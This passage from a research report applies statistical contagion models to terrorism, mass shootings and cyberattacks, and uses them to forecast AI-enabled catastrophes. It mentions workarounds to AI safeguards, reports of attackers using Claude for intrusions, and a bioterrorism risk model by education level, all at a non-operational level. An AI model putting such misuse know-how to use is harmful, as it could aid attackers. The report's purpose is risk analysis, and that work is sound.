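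The model's background rate offers a simpler explanation for an n of 1 than an insurgency on the edge of explosive growth. That rate depended on population and hardly changed over the period, while Taliban attacks increased sharply, so the model could fit the increase only as triggering. Likewise, if a district was dangerous for reasons unrelated to its population, the model would count its repeated attacks as triggering. Jun and Cook themselves warn that triggering can stand in for a poorly specified background.

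They also fitted about 2,560 attacks in Nigeria between 2009 and 2017 by Boko Haram and by attackers whom the database calls Fulani extremists. Two groups give four branching ratios, because an attack by either group can trigger more by either group. In the best model, a Boko Haram attack directly triggers an average of 0.34 more by Boko Haram and 0.28 by the Fulani attackers. An attack by the Fulani attackers directly triggers an average of 0.24 more by them and 0.71 by Boko Haram. Together these ratios act like a single n of about 0.74, which means the expected number of attacks is multiplied by about 0.74 from one generation to the next.

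This model predicted the 2018 attacks better than one without triggering between the groups, but its largest ratio is implausible as a measure of direct influence. Read that way, the ratio would mean that Fulani attacks in central Nigeria regularly prompted Boko Haram attacks around 600 km away, after an average delay of seven months. The model also accounted for fewer than half of the Boko Haram attacks, which Jun and Cook suggest may be due to an inadequate background rate.

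### Adding severity to the model

A forecaster can combine a Hawkes process with any severity distribution, just as with a Poisson process. Patel, Shand and colleagues (2021) did this in *Spatio-Temporal Extreme Event Modeling of Terror Insurgencies* for more than 10,000 attacks in Afghanistan between 2013 and 2018. They measured severity in casualties (deaths plus injuries) and used a whole-number version of the generalized Pareto distribution for attacks with more than two.

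The estimated tail exponent fell from about 3.1 at the start of 2013 to 2.5 at the end of 2018, but the uncertainty is large enough that it may not have changed. The scale of the distribution clearly grew, by a factor of about 2.6, not counting a separate effect of nearby cities. Attacks with many casualties therefore became a larger share of all attacks, so the usual assumption that severities always come from the same distribution failed within six years.

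Patel and colleagues let triggering depend on an attack's casualties as well as on time and distance, without assuming a particular shape for that dependence. Their result therefore does not reduce to one branching ratio and one average delay, which makes it hard to compare with others. They forecast that attacks with 20 or more casualties would keep increasing until 2021, especially around Kabul. They saw the Taliban's victory that year as consistent with the forecast, but had no attack data for 2019–2021 to test it.

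### When the record gives only the day

The likelihood of a Hawkes process depends on exact times, but terrorism databases usually give only dates. Some researchers assign each attack a random time of day, while others, such as Porter and White, use a model with daily steps. Lambe, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric inference for the discretely observed multivariate Hawkes process*, developed a method that avoids both. For given parameters, it generates many sets of exact times that match the daily counts and weights each set by its probability under the model. The average weight estimates the likelihood of the counts, and the method uses this estimate to search for plausible parameters.

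Lambe and colleagues tested the method on 500 simulated datasets with known parameters. Even when counting periods averaged more than ten events, its estimates of n had almost no bias, while two of the three rival methods were clearly biased.

They then applied it to attacks on both sides of the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan from January 2018 to June 2021. On average, an attack in the Afghan provinces of Kabul or Nangarhar directly triggered 0.24 more attacks in those two provinces and 0.15 in the Pakistani province of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa. An attack in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa triggered 0.08 more there and 0.44 in the two Afghan provinces, although the last estimate has a standard error of 0.17. Together, the four ratios are equivalent to an n of 0.42.

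The delays suggest that triggering within a region and triggering across the border are different processes. Within each region, triggered attacks followed after a few hours on average, and Lambe and colleagues suggest attackers had coordinated them in advance. If so, these attacks are parts of one event, and counting them that way would remove much of the triggering within regions. Across the border, the average delay was about a month, which leaves time for retaliation or for a common influence on both regions.

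### Why the branching ratios differ

The fitted values differ widely, but so do the models' assumptions about the background rate.

| Study | Attacks | Background rate | Branching ratio | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porter and White | Indonesia, 1994–2000 | Constant | 0.89 | 38 days |
| Jun and Cook | Taliban in Afghanistan, 2002–2013 | Depends on population | 1.00 | 117 days |
| Jun and Cook | Two groups in Nigeria, 2009–2017 | Constant | 0.74 overall | 43 to 304 days |
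| Lambe and colleagues | Afghan–Pakistani border, 2018–2021 | Changes over time | 0.42 overall | Hours within a region, a month across the border |

These numbers are a poor guide to AI-enabled catastrophes because they come from armed campaigns with hundreds or thousands of attacks, most of them small, and none measures how much one mass-casualty attack raises the chance of another.

The differences between rows also don't show that attacks are more contagious in some places than in others. The two estimates that include Afghanistan cover different years and areas, but how each model treats the background rate probably matters as much. In Lambe and colleagues' model, the background rate in Kabul and Nangarhar rose from about 0.13 attacks a day in October 2019 to 1.08 in June 2021, as US forces withdrew. If they had assumed a constant background rate, the model would have attributed much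 of that eightfold rise to earlier attacks, and the branching ratio would have been higher.

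## Telling imitation apart from a shared cause

A high branching ratio is weak evidence that attackers imitate one another, because a burst of recorded attacks can arise in at least four ways. People may copy an attack they have heard about. A single group may carry out a campaign. An outside factor, such as a war or a new weapon, may raise everyone's rate of attack. Or attacks may occur at a steady rate but be reported in bursts.

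A Hawkes process can fit clusters caused by copying, by one group's campaign or by outside factors, but these causes call for different responses. Less publicity might reduce copying, for example, but it would not stop a campaign, which ends when the group gives up or the police arrest its members. Outside factors can also act too slowly to notice in a short record. Chuang and D'Orsogna describe a theory by the political scientist David Rapoport that terrorism comes in waves of about 40 years, each with its own ideology and tactics. Ten years of data from such a wave would show only a gradual rise or fall.

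### How a rising background looks like excitation

Suppose attacks occur independently, at 10 a year for five years and then 30 a year for the next five. A forecaster fits a Hawkes process with a constant background rate μ. Its expected rate is μ plus n times a weighted average of the recent rate, which is about 10 in the first period and 30 in the second. Matching both periods requires μ + 10n = 10 and μ + 30n = 30. The only solution is μ = 0 and n = 1, which would mean that earlier attacks triggered every later one, even though the attacks were independent.

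Random variation in the recent average pulls the estimate somewhat below 1. With an average delay of six months, the best-fitting n in this example would be about 0.8. The forecaster would conclude that stopping one attack prevents about four more, when it actually prevents none.

Filimonov and Sornette (2013), in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, found the same error in simulations while disputing a claim that financial markets operate close to n = 1. When they joined Poisson processes with different rates into one series, the fitted n was close to 1, although its true value was 0. When they joined two Hawkes processes that both had n = 0.5, the estimate was 0.9 if the background rates differed by 40% and 1 if they differed by 60%.

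Errors in recorded times can also inflate the estimate of n. Filimonov and Sornette simulated independent events that an exchange released in one-second bundles, then spread each bundle over much less than a second, as an analyst who trusted the time stamps too much might do. The estimate of n rose to about 0.86. *Social feedback amplifies emotional language in online video live chats* (2024) reports that earthquake models that ignore regional differences in the background also give an n too close to 1.

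A model can account for a shared cause by letting the background rate change over time. *Cox-Hawkes* (2022), for instance, combines a randomly varying background with self-excitation. But if the background can change as quickly as the attack rate, the model will attribute triggered attacks to the background, and the estimate of n will fall towards zero.

Sornette (2026), in *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes*, explains that the overall rate of events can't show whether the background or n changed, because either change can produce the same rise and fall. The delays between events can help, since triggered events tend to follow earlier ones after a typical delay and background events do not. He simulated 200 records in which n temporarily rose from 0.65 to 1.35, and 200 in which the background temporarily rose fivefold. His method, which compared both explanations, detected the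 rise of n above 1 in 71% of the first group and wrongly reported one in 0.5% of the second.

These results are encouraging, but the simulated records contained hundreds of events and the method used the true average delay. When a simpler version assumed a delay twice the true one, false alarms rose from 4% to 34%. For the 2015 MERS outbreak in South Korea, Sornette could take the average delay between successive cases, 12.6 days, from separate research, but nobody has a comparable measurement of the delay between an attack and its imitation.

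### Violence in Iraq under two background models

Clark and Dixon (2017), in *Modeling and Estimation for Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Models of Terrorist Activity*, show how much the background rate matters for real attacks. They counted 6,263 attacks in Iraq between 2003 and 2010, taken from the Global Terrorism Database, by month in 155 districts. In their model, the expected number of attacks in a district each month is a background rate plus η times the number there the month before, so η is a branching ratio for triggering from one month to the next.

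They tried two models of background violence, both of which accounted for population and for whether a district was mostly Sunni. In the first, neighbouring districts had similar rates, but unusually high background violence in one month did not carry over to the next. Only η could then explain why violence persisted, and they estimated it at between 0.35 and 0.37. In the second, a district's background violence depended on the previous month's level there and in neighbouring districts, as it might if insurgents moved around. The estimate of η then fell to between 0 and 0.04.

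Clark and Dixon compared the fits with the deviance information criterion, where lower is better. With the first background, adding triggering improved the score from 9,370 to 8,722. With the second, adding triggering made it slightly worse, from 8,664 to 8,699. The best of the four models therefore had no self-excitation, but a researcher who tried only the first background would have found strong evidence for it.

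This conclusion applies only to triggering across months. If one attack inspired another in the same district a week later, both would usually fall in the same monthly count, and η can't detect triggering within a month.

### The dispute over mass killings

Mass killings in the United States are a better test of imitation, because most of the killers know of one another only through the news. In *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings*, Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2015) fitted a Hawkes model to 232 mass killings between 2006 and 2013, each with at least four deaths, not counting the killer's. They used a running average of the data as the model's background rate, so that it could follow slow changes.

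Towers and colleagues estimated that each mass killing triggered 0.28 more (95% interval 0.10 to 0.56), after an average delay of 13 days (interval 5 to 59). The estimate was 0.30 for the 176 mass killings that involved firearms and 0.22 for a separate set of 188 school shootings. For shootings with at least three people shot but fewer than four killed, it was 0.28, but the interval included zero. They suggest that these shootings are too common to attract as much attention as mass killings do.

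The killings did not cluster geographically, which is consistent with national news spreading the idea. But the study did not measure news coverage, and the paper warns that unknown biases in the privately compiled data might have caused the pattern. Towers told The Trace (2023) that contagion might account for 20 to 30% of the killings, but not for all of the clustering in time.

Lankford and Tomek analysed the same 232 killings in *Mass killings in the United States from 2006 to 2013* (2018) and found no short-term contagion. They compared the clusters in the real dates with those in 500 sets of random dates. They also compared killings that had received different amounts of public attention. They accepted that copying might happen over longer periods.

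A large part of the disagreement comes from the statistical power of the tests. Lankford and Tomek relied heavily on the share of killings that came within 14 days of the previous one. In their reply, *Detecting the contagion effect in mass killings*, Towers, Mubayi and Castillo-Chavez (2018) calculated that this share should be 69% if killings are independent and 71% under their contagion model. The observed share was 71%. With 231 gaps between killings, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so this test had little chance of detecting contagion of the estimated strength. The two predictions are close because the contagion model has more gaps of a few days but fewer of one to two weeks, and the 14-day limit counts both.

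The reply is right about this test, but it overstates the evidence for contagion. It reports a lower AIC for the contagion model (260.8) than for random dates (272.3), and a similar advantage on killings from 2014 to 2017. However, the random-date model assumes a constant rate, while the contagion model also lets the background rate change, which might explain some of the improvement. The test in the 2015 paper was fairer because it used the same background with and without contagion. It favoured contagion for the 232 killings (p = 0.004).

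Boyd and Molyneux (2021), in *Assessing the contagiousness of mass shootings with nonparametric Hawkes processes*, reported much stronger contagion. Their nonparametric fit divides the time after a shooting into intervals, such as the first two weeks and the rest of the first three months, and estimates the amount of triggering in each, rather than assuming that triggering fades exponentially. They applied it to four lists of shootings, always with a constant background rate.

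| List | Shootings | Triggered by each shooting | Share of triggering within two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brady Campaign, 2005–2013 | 477 | 0.90 | 23% |
| Stanford, 1999–2016 | 262 | 0.72 | 60% |
| Gun Violence Archive, 2012–2020 | 2,669 | 0.66 | 90% |
| Mother Jones, 1999–2020 | 92 | 0.46 | 2% |

Boyd and Molyneux attribute their higher estimates to their method's ability to detect long delays, which an exponential curve would miss. A changing background rate explains the estimates at least as well. In the Mother Jones list, 40% of the shootings happened in the last five of the 21 years covered, and a model with a constant background rate can account for such a rise only through triggering. They recognize this problem and recommend that future models let the background rate vary over time.

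The Gun Violence Archive result is harder to explain by a slow rise in shootings, because nearly all the estimated triggering happens within two weeks. But the archive's list includes gang violence, in which one shooting can provoke another in reprisal. This is real triggering, but not imitation of news coverage. If shootings are more common in summer, a model that assumes a constant background rate would also count each summer's increase as contagion.

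Preventing one killing would prevent about 0.4 more on average if the branching ratio is 0.28, and nine more if it is 0.90.

*Modeling Perpetrators' Fate-to-Fate Contagion in Public Mass Shootings In The United States* (Diouane and Silver, 2026) illustrates both the problem and a partial solution. It tests whether an attacker's death or survival influenced later attackers, using 200 public shootings between 1966 and 2024. Over the whole period, each attack whose perpetrator survived appeared to trigger 0.34 attacks in which the perpetrator died at the scene, after an average of 20 days. But the model failed a residual check because the pattern of attacks had changed over the decades. Fitting the years before and after 2000 separately gave estimates of 0.10 and 0.25, and reduced the delays to between two and four days.

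Even the smaller estimates are doubtful. Diouane and Silver assumed in advance that every value between 0 and 1 was equally likely for each branching ratio, so their intervals could not include zero. With so few attacks, this assumption also raises the estimates of small effects. Their four ratios for the period since 2000 are equivalent to a single branching ratio n of about 0.1.

*Random Acts of Violence?* (King and Jacobson, 2017) examined 323 mass killings between 2006 and 2016. Killings of a single type, such as family killings or public killings, appeared memoryless, but all the types together did not. Independent Poisson processes remain Poisson when combined, so the types may influence one another or share a cause, or the smaller samples may hide clustering. *Temporal analysis of the clustering and hypothesized social contagion of mass killing* (Hornberger, King and Jacobson, 2025)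 found no prominent contagion, though according to Diouane and Silver it found some evidence of a subtle effect.

The evidence is therefore compatible with weak short-term contagion, in which each killing causes perhaps 0.1 to 0.3 more on average, but it does not establish that contagion occurs. It gives little support to values near 0.9.

### Imitation that takes years

Models of this kind can also miss imitation. Diouane and Silver cite research by Adam Lankford and Jason Silva on mass shooters who copied a particular earlier attacker. Nearly 80% of them attacked more than a year after their role model, and the average gap was about eight years. A Hawkes model limited to effects over days or weeks would count these attacks as background. If more people copy famous attacks as time passes, the background rate will appear to rise, and a forecaster may mistake imitation for a shared cause.

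A finding of no contagion within two weeks can be correct even if many attackers have role models. In reviewing the research, *When severe violence becomes a script* distinguishes studies of timing, which test whether the number of attacks rises after an earlier one, from case studies, which test whether a particular person copied another. A short-term rise in attacks matters more for a forecast covering the next month, but slow imitation could matter just as much for one covering decades.

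### Hijackings and product tampering

Outside the United States, there were 19 aircraft hijackings from 1961 to 1967, 174 from 1968 to 1972 and 56 in the years that followed. The rise might reflect imitation, but it might also reflect a shared cause such as political conflict or weak airport security. Timing is more informative when researchers can compare events that should inspire imitation with events that should not.

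In 1986, the sociologist Robert Holden published a study of hijacking attempts in the United States between 1968 and 1972. He separated hijackings for transport from those for ransom, and successes from failures. Successful hijackings in the United States led to more attempts of the same type. He found no such effect for failed hijackings or for hijackings in other countries.

This pattern is better evidence of imitation than a burst alone. A political crisis that made everyone more likely to hijack aircraft would not obviously produce more attempts only after successes, or only of the same type. But weak security might produce this pattern, because it makes hijackings more attractive and more likely to succeed. A model of contagion should therefore include changes in security. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005) estimated how several major counter-hijacking measures affected the rate of attempts,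 separately for hijackers with different motives.

Product tampering shows how copying and reporting can rise together. In 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after someone poisoned packages of the painkiller Tylenol. In the following month, the US Food and Drug Administration counted about 270 reports of suspected product tampering but judged only about 36 to be genuine. A count of reports would therefore have overstated the number of genuine cases more than sevenfold. The 36 genuine cases suggest copying, since the method was unusual and had just been in the news, but shops and customers were also looking harder and might have missed some of those cases in an ordinary month.

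### Evidence that separates the causes

The most useful date is often when people learned of an attack, which can be later than the attack itself. If police keep an attack secret for a month, imitation should begin after the announcement, while a shared cause would produce more attacks during that month. A similar comparison is possible when a large unrelated news story pushes an attack off the front pages.

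Tests of whether publicity encourages mass shootings have so far given mixed results. *When severe violence becomes a script* summarizes a study by James Alan Fox and colleagues in which shootings increased news coverage, but coverage had little detectable short-term effect on shootings. *What have we learned from the time trend of mass shootings* found a significant effect of online coverage, even after adjusting for the order of the incidents. However, it considered only coverage of the most recent shooting and could not measure the growth of social media, which may have increased exposure to all the shootings.

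Similarity between two attacks is evidence of copying if the method is unusual and the news described it. The criminologist Ray Surette has proposed criteria for identifying a copycat crime, including the order of events, shared themes and specific details, repeated viewing of the original, and statements by the offender or others. These criteria are stronger in combination, because two attackers may independently choose the same common weapon. Members of one group may also learn the same method in training, so investigators have to rule out a campaign by a single group.

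One way to test for copying is to compare people who heard about the first attack with people who could not have heard about it. If attacks rise equally in both groups, copying is not the main explanation. If they rise only among people who heard, copying becomes more likely, though those people may have other things in common, such as internet access. This comparison is hard to make when the news spreads worldwide.

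### AI releases and publicised attacks

The release of a capable AI model, or the spread of a method for bypassing a model's safeguards, is a shared cause if it helps many attackers who have no contact with one another. Attackers might instead imitate a publicised attack involving AI. No list of AI-enabled attacks is long enough to show which effect is larger, but the two would produce different patterns of attacks.

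| | Shared cause | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| When attacks increase | After people gain access and learn to use the model, even if no attack makes the news | After news of an attack |
| Who attacks | Unconnected people with access to the model | People who heard about the attack |
| Methods | Varied, but all within the model's abilities | Similar to the publicised attack |
| When the increase ends | When access or safeguards change | As attention fades, unless copied attacks renew it |

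An invented example shows how the timing could help. Suppose there is normally one attempted attack a month, a new model triples this rate, and no attempt becomes public for two months. A forecaster who later gets the police records should find about six attempts in those two months if the release raised the rate at once, and about two if it did not. The chance of finding five or more is 72% in the first case and 5% in the second.

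This test works only for attempts or small attacks. If the release raised the rate of catastrophes from one to three a century, two months without a catastrophe would provide almost no information.

Developers release new models so often that nearly every burst of attacks will come soon after a release, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the release caused the attacks. It would be more convincing if investigators found that unconnected attackers had used the same model for a task they could not have done before, or if attacks became less frequent after the developer fixed a particular weakness in that model.

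A shared cause also calls for a different response than imitation does. The developer can repair the safeguards or restrict access, and a forecaster should raise the estimated rate at the time of release, without waiting for an attack. If anyone can download the model's files, the developer can't recall them, so the increase may be lasting rather than temporary.

If an attack prompts imitators, the most urgent period begins when news of it spreads. Governments could then increase protection for likely targets, and news organizations could leave out details of the method.

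The release of a more capable model and a publicised attack can reinforce each other. An attack is copied only if someone hears about it, wants to repeat it and is able to, and the new model may increase the number of people who are able. If this raised the branching ratio from 0.3 to 0.6, the average number of attacks in a cluster would rise from about 1.4 to 2.5, even with no change in the background rate.

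The effect of AI help on copying would depend on whether ability or motivation is the main obstacle. According to *When severe violence becomes a script*, Surette concludes that copycat crime is more common when the media supply usable instructions, as in some property crime, and rarer in violence where few people have the motive. AI help would therefore increase copying most among people who already want to attack but lack the skill. A forecaster would have to model effects on both the background rate and the branching ratio, because restricting access to AI would reduce both, while limiting publicity would mainly reduce the branching ratio.

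## Severity and clustering in cyberattacks

Mass-casualty attacks are too rare to show whether AI is changing their size or timing, but cyberattacks are far more common. *Multivariate Self-Exciting Processes with Dependencies (MSPD)* (Hillairet, 2026) reports that Hackmageddon, a public database, lists more than 19,000 cyber events from 2018 to 2024. Evidence of AI use is also better for cyberattacks, because AI companies can see people trying to hack with their models. A flaw in one popular program can also expose thousands of organizations at once, a kind of dependence that is rare in bombings.

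### The size of data breaches

Most research on the severity of cyberattacks covers data breaches and measures their size by the number of records involved, such as card numbers or passwords. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, studied 956 breaches between 2000 and 2008, mainly in the United States. Above about 70,000 records, the sizes followed a power law with α = 1.7 (± 0.1), which implies an infinite mean. The tail is much heavier than that of terrorism, for which α is estimated at 2.4. The exponent was about the same for businesses, universities, government agencies and medical organizations.

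Their explanation is that a few organizations hold most of the data. The number of organizations larger than S falls roughly as 1/S, and the largest breaches at organizations of size S grow as S^1.3. If an intruder is about as likely to take many records as few, the chance of losing more than V records falls as V^(−1/1.3), which gives α = 1.77. The tail would then depend more on how organizations store data than on attackers' skill.

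When α is below 2, the total number of stolen records grows faster than the number of breaches, because the largest breach is usually bigger when there are more breaches. With α = 1.7, doubling the number of breaches typically multiplies the total by about 2.7. A rising total is therefore poor evidence that breaches are getting worse.

Researchers have disagreed about whether data breaches are getting worse. Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, analyzed 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records each between 2007 and April 2015. The number of breaches per year was stable, but the power-law exponent α fell from 1.57 to 1.37, which means that very large breaches became a greater share of the total. They also estimated that no breach could exceed about 200 million records, a limit they expected to grow by half within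 five years.

Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, found no trend in the size or frequency of 2,253 US data breaches from 2005 to 2015. A log-normal distribution fitted all but the very largest breaches, and they considered its tail indistinguishable from Maillart and Sornette's power law. Even in simulations with no trend, the yearly total of exposed records rose about fourfold or more in 17.6% of year-to-year comparisons.

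Their model allowed the typical size of a breach to change over time, but not the spread of sizes, so it could miss a tail that was getting heavier. Most of the breaches they studied were accidents, such as lost laptops. They analyzed malicious breaches separately, but that group included theft by insiders. Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019), in *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond*, separated hacks by outsiders from other breaches, using 1,713 US breaches of more than 10,000 records between 2005 and 2017. The number of hacks above that size grew by 8% a year, and the number above a million records by 19%. The α for hacks fell from 1.6–1.7 before 2007 to 1.3–1.4 after 2015, while other breaches showed no clear trend. The evidence for a worsening tail is therefore fairly good, but only for hacks. The shape of that tail is still uncertain, since a log-normal and a power law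 with an upper limit fitted the recent hacks equally well.

The largest breach is a problem for both earlier models. In 2017 Yahoo disclosed that a theft had exposed all 3 billion of its accounts, 15 times the limit estimated in 2015. The theft happened in 2013, within the period the estimate covered, but was not yet public when the estimate was made. Under the distributions that Edwards and colleagues fitted, the chance of a US breach this large in the three years from September 2015 was about 0.3%. Under a power law with Maillart and Sornette's exponent and no upper limit, it was about 7%. The comparison favors the power law, unlike the terrorism record for 2012–2021, but it is not a fair test because it starts from an event already known to be extreme. A stricter definition of sensitive records might also exclude many of the accounts.

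### Converting records into money

Catastrophe thresholds are set in deaths or money, so a forecaster has to convert the number of records breached into a financial loss. Large breaches cost less per record. Wheatley and colleagues (2019) cite an average of $148 per record for breaches of up to 100,000 records, but $1 to $5 for those above 50 million.

If the cost of a breach grows as the number of records to the power c, then dividing α − 1 for records by c gives α − 1 for cost. One analysis of moderate breaches put c at 0.76, and another that included larger breaches put it at 0.3. If α is 1.35 for records, it is 1.46 for cost under the first estimate and 2.17 under the second. The same distribution of breach sizes therefore gives an infinite mean cost with the first estimate and a finite one with the second.

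Direct estimates from financial losses lie between these values. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites work by Martin Eling and co-authors that implies an α of 1.6 to 1.7 for cyber losses in general. In one database of 1,579 breach-related losses above $100,000, the mean was $43 million and the median was $1.5 million. Eling and Jan Wirfs also inferred that costs were not rising, so the worsening seen in stolen records may not apply to financial losses.

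### Clustering in time

Hillairet rejects the Poisson process for cyberattacks partly because the number of events in one month predicts the number in the next. In the Hackmageddon data for 2018–2022, the correlation between successive months was 0.91. But the yearly count doubled over that period, from 1,310 to 2,649. Independent attacks whose rate rose in line with the yearly counts would also give a correlation of about 0.9, so the observed correlation is evidence against a constant rate but not against independence.

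A better test for clustering allows for the upward trend in hacks. In the 2019 study of breaches, half-yearly counts of hacks still varied more than a Poisson process with a rising average would, and the dispersion index grew from 2 to 3.5. For the 41 hacks above 10 million records, the excess variation was small enough to be due to chance. Edwards and colleagues likewise found that daily counts of all breaches were clustered, while counts of breaches above 500,000 records fitted a Poisson distribution.

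Large breaches can look independent because they are rare, even if breaches in general come in bursts. If each breach has the same independent chance p of being large, and the index of dispersion for all breaches is D, the index for large breaches is 1 + p(D − 1). An index of 3.5 for all breaches becomes 1.25 for large ones if one breach in ten is large, and 1.025 if one in a hundred is. A lower index for large breaches therefore does not mean that they have different causes.

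*Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) describes how insurance researchers have used both shared-cause and Hawkes processes to model these bursts. In *Multivariate Hawkes process for cyber insurance*, Bessy-Roland, Boumezoued and Hillairet (2020) fitted a Hawkes model to US data breaches, in which a breach of one type or in one industry could raise the rate of others. The model fitted better when the effect of a breach built up after a delay instead of peaking immediately. But public lists of breaches often give the date of disclosure, so this delay may partly reflect how organizations report them.

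In *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation*, Boumezoued, Cherkaoui and Hillairet (2023) extended the Hawkes model so that each newly published vulnerability (a software flaw that attackers might exploit) also raises the rate of attacks. They fitted it to the 2,528 attacks that Hackmageddon listed for 2021, using three lists of vulnerabilities.

| Vulnerabilities in the model | Number in 2021 | Branching ratio |
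|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.61 |
| Those named in Hackmageddon | 128 | 0.58 |
| Those on a US government list of exploited flaws | 175 | 0.56 |
| All published flaws rated above 5 out of 10 | 17,829 | 0.36 |

On these figures, the average cluster shrinks from 2.6 attacks to 1.6 when the model includes the fullest list of outside causes. Much of the apparent contagion therefore came from shared causes, as in the Iraqi data described earlier. The short lists made little difference, so a forecaster with an incomplete list may greatly overestimate contagion.

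Even the 0.36 may not measure contagion. In the fitted model, the average delay between an attack and one it triggers is about 13 hours, but Hackmageddon records only the date of each attack. The fit therefore mostly reflects day-to-day differences in the number of attacks. The working week could cause some of these differences. If fewer attacks and vulnerabilities are dated on weekends, that pattern could appear in the fit as both kinds of excitation.

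### One flaw, many victims

A cyberattack can cause thousands of losses almost simultaneously, whereas events in a Hawkes process or a shared-cause process arrive one at a time. The best-known case is NotPetya in June 2017. The attackers, whom the US and British governments identified as Russian military intelligence, hid malware in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. The malware then spread by itself through company networks, helped by a Windows flaw for which Microsoft had released a patch three months earlier that many firms had not yet installed.

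The NotPetya malware reached companies far from Ukraine. The drug maker Merck lost about $870 million, a European subsidiary of FedEx $400 million and the shipping company Maersk up to $300 million. The White House estimated the total damage at $10 billion. If the threshold for a catastrophe is $1 billion, NotPetya meets it when all the losses count as one event, but none of these three losses meets it alone. As with coordinated bombings, it is better to count NotPetya as one event and include the number of victims in its severity.

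An insurer can't treat losses at different firms as independent. Suppose it covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% annual chance of a loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects ten a year and will almost never see more than 25. But suppose half of each firm's risk comes from a flaw in software they all use, which attackers exploit once in 40 years, hitting a fifth of the firms. The average is still ten losses a year, but a typical year has about five and a year when the flaw is exploited has about 205. The dispersion index of the yearly losses rises from about 1 to 98. Covering more firms that use the same software would not diversify this risk away.

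To estimate how large cyber events can become, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026, *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*) used a language model to help sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024, and found more than 150 events with at least two victims. The number of victims per event, adjusted for the number of claims each year, fitted a power law with α = 1.74 (p = 0.52), though they could not rule out a log-normal. The largest event was the 2023 attack on users of the file-transfer program MOVEit. The data also include the 2024 CrowdStrike failure, which was caused by a faulty software update, not an attack.

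The estimated return period for an event 100 times as large as MOVEit is about 206 years, with a standard deviation of 621 years. The estimated cost of such an event, up to $200 billion, assumes that losses grow in proportion to the number of victims. The return period is an average across thousands of resampled datasets, and a few datasets with light tails can raise it a great deal. Calculating it directly from α = 1.74 gives about 130 years.

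Henderson and colleagues also give a reason the true tail may be lighter. As news of NotPetya spread, companies not yet infected switched off their computers. Very large events give people time and reason to protect themselves, and a power law fitted to small events does not account for this.

### Has AI changed the pattern?

AI has made it easier for one attacker to pursue many targets. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organizations and demand payment. In November 2025 it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 organizations, with the AI doing 80 to 90% of the work. Only a few of those intrusions succeeded. These cases are evidence that AI made particular campaigns faster and larger, but we cannot tell from them how many attacks would have happened without AI.

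The number of recorded attacks has grown. Subtracting the yearly Hackmageddon counts for 2018–2022 from Hillairet's total leaves about 8,400 attacks for 2023 and 2024, or 4,200 a year, compared with 2,649 in 2022. The count was already growing by an average of 19% a year before chatbots became widely available, and at that rate it would have averaged about 3,500 a year in 2023 and 2024. AI might explain some of the difference, but so might more thorough collection, since the database depends on one person's judgment of which attacks are significant.

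The parameters in Hillairet's 2026 presentation imply about 4,150 attacks a year, so they apparently describe 2023 or 2024. They give a branching ratio of 0.35, almost the same as the 0.36 for 2021, so there is no sign that clustering had changed by then. The model attributes most of the increase in attacks since 2021 to vulnerabilities, which directly prompted about two attacks a day in 2021 and about four in the later fit. If AI helps attackers find and exploit vulnerabilities, it could increase the number of these attacks without changing the branching ratio.

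These datasets also do not show that AI has made the tail heavier. Henderson and colleagues fitted 2020–2024 as a single period, and the heavier tail for hacks appeared before generative AI. All of the data end in 2024 or earlier, too early to show any effect of the much more capable AI agents of 2025 and 2026. A small effect would also be hard to detect. Even with 150 events in the tail before and after a change, α would have to fall by about 0.17 to be distinguishable from chance.

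### What carries over to mass-casualty attacks

The cyber data are directly relevant to catastrophes measured in money, such as an attack that shuts down many companies. They are of little use for estimating the size of attacks measured in deaths. An intruder can copy a billion records almost as easily as a thousand, but bombings and shootings are much harder to scale up. The exponents for data breaches therefore should not replace those for terrorism. A branching ratio based on delays of hours also should not be applied to attacks that take months to prepare.

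The lesson about outside causes applies better to AI misuse. A forecaster who wants to know whether AI-enabled attacks trigger one another needs a dated list of model releases and known ways around their safeguards, just as Boumezoued and colleagues needed a list of vulnerabilities. The list should include releases and workarounds that no known attacker has used, because omitting such cases made the short lists of vulnerabilities so uninformative.

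A way around an AI model's safeguards would probably not lead to simultaneous mass-casualty attacks, because each attacker would still have to prepare separately, spreading the attacks over weeks or months. A contagious pathogen is a closer parallel to NotPetya because it also spreads by itself. A forecaster who counted each outbreak from a single release as a separate event would underestimate the severity of that release.

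## What published estimates of AI-enabled catastrophe assume

Nobody is known to have caused an epidemic with the help of AI, so published estimates of that risk rely on judgments about the steps an attacker would have to complete, or on forecasters' opinions. These estimates still assume a model of how events arrive, even when it is unstated.

### A model built from an attacker's steps

The most detailed public estimate comes from GovAI, an AI governance research organization. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates how often lone actors will cause an epidemic. The paper defines a lone actor as one to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organization, and it counts an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years.

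The model divides the world's potential attackers into three groups by education. For each group, it multiplies the number of people who could afford the equipment by the share with enough laboratory skill, the share who would get past practical obstacles and the police, and the share who would try in a given year.

| | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | People with a science or engineering degree | Everyone else |
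|---|---|---|---|
| People who could afford it | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share with the laboratory skill | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Share of those not stopped | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Share of those who try each year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |

(The study's summary tables label the third row as the share who *are* stopped, but the calculation uses these figures as the share who succeed.)

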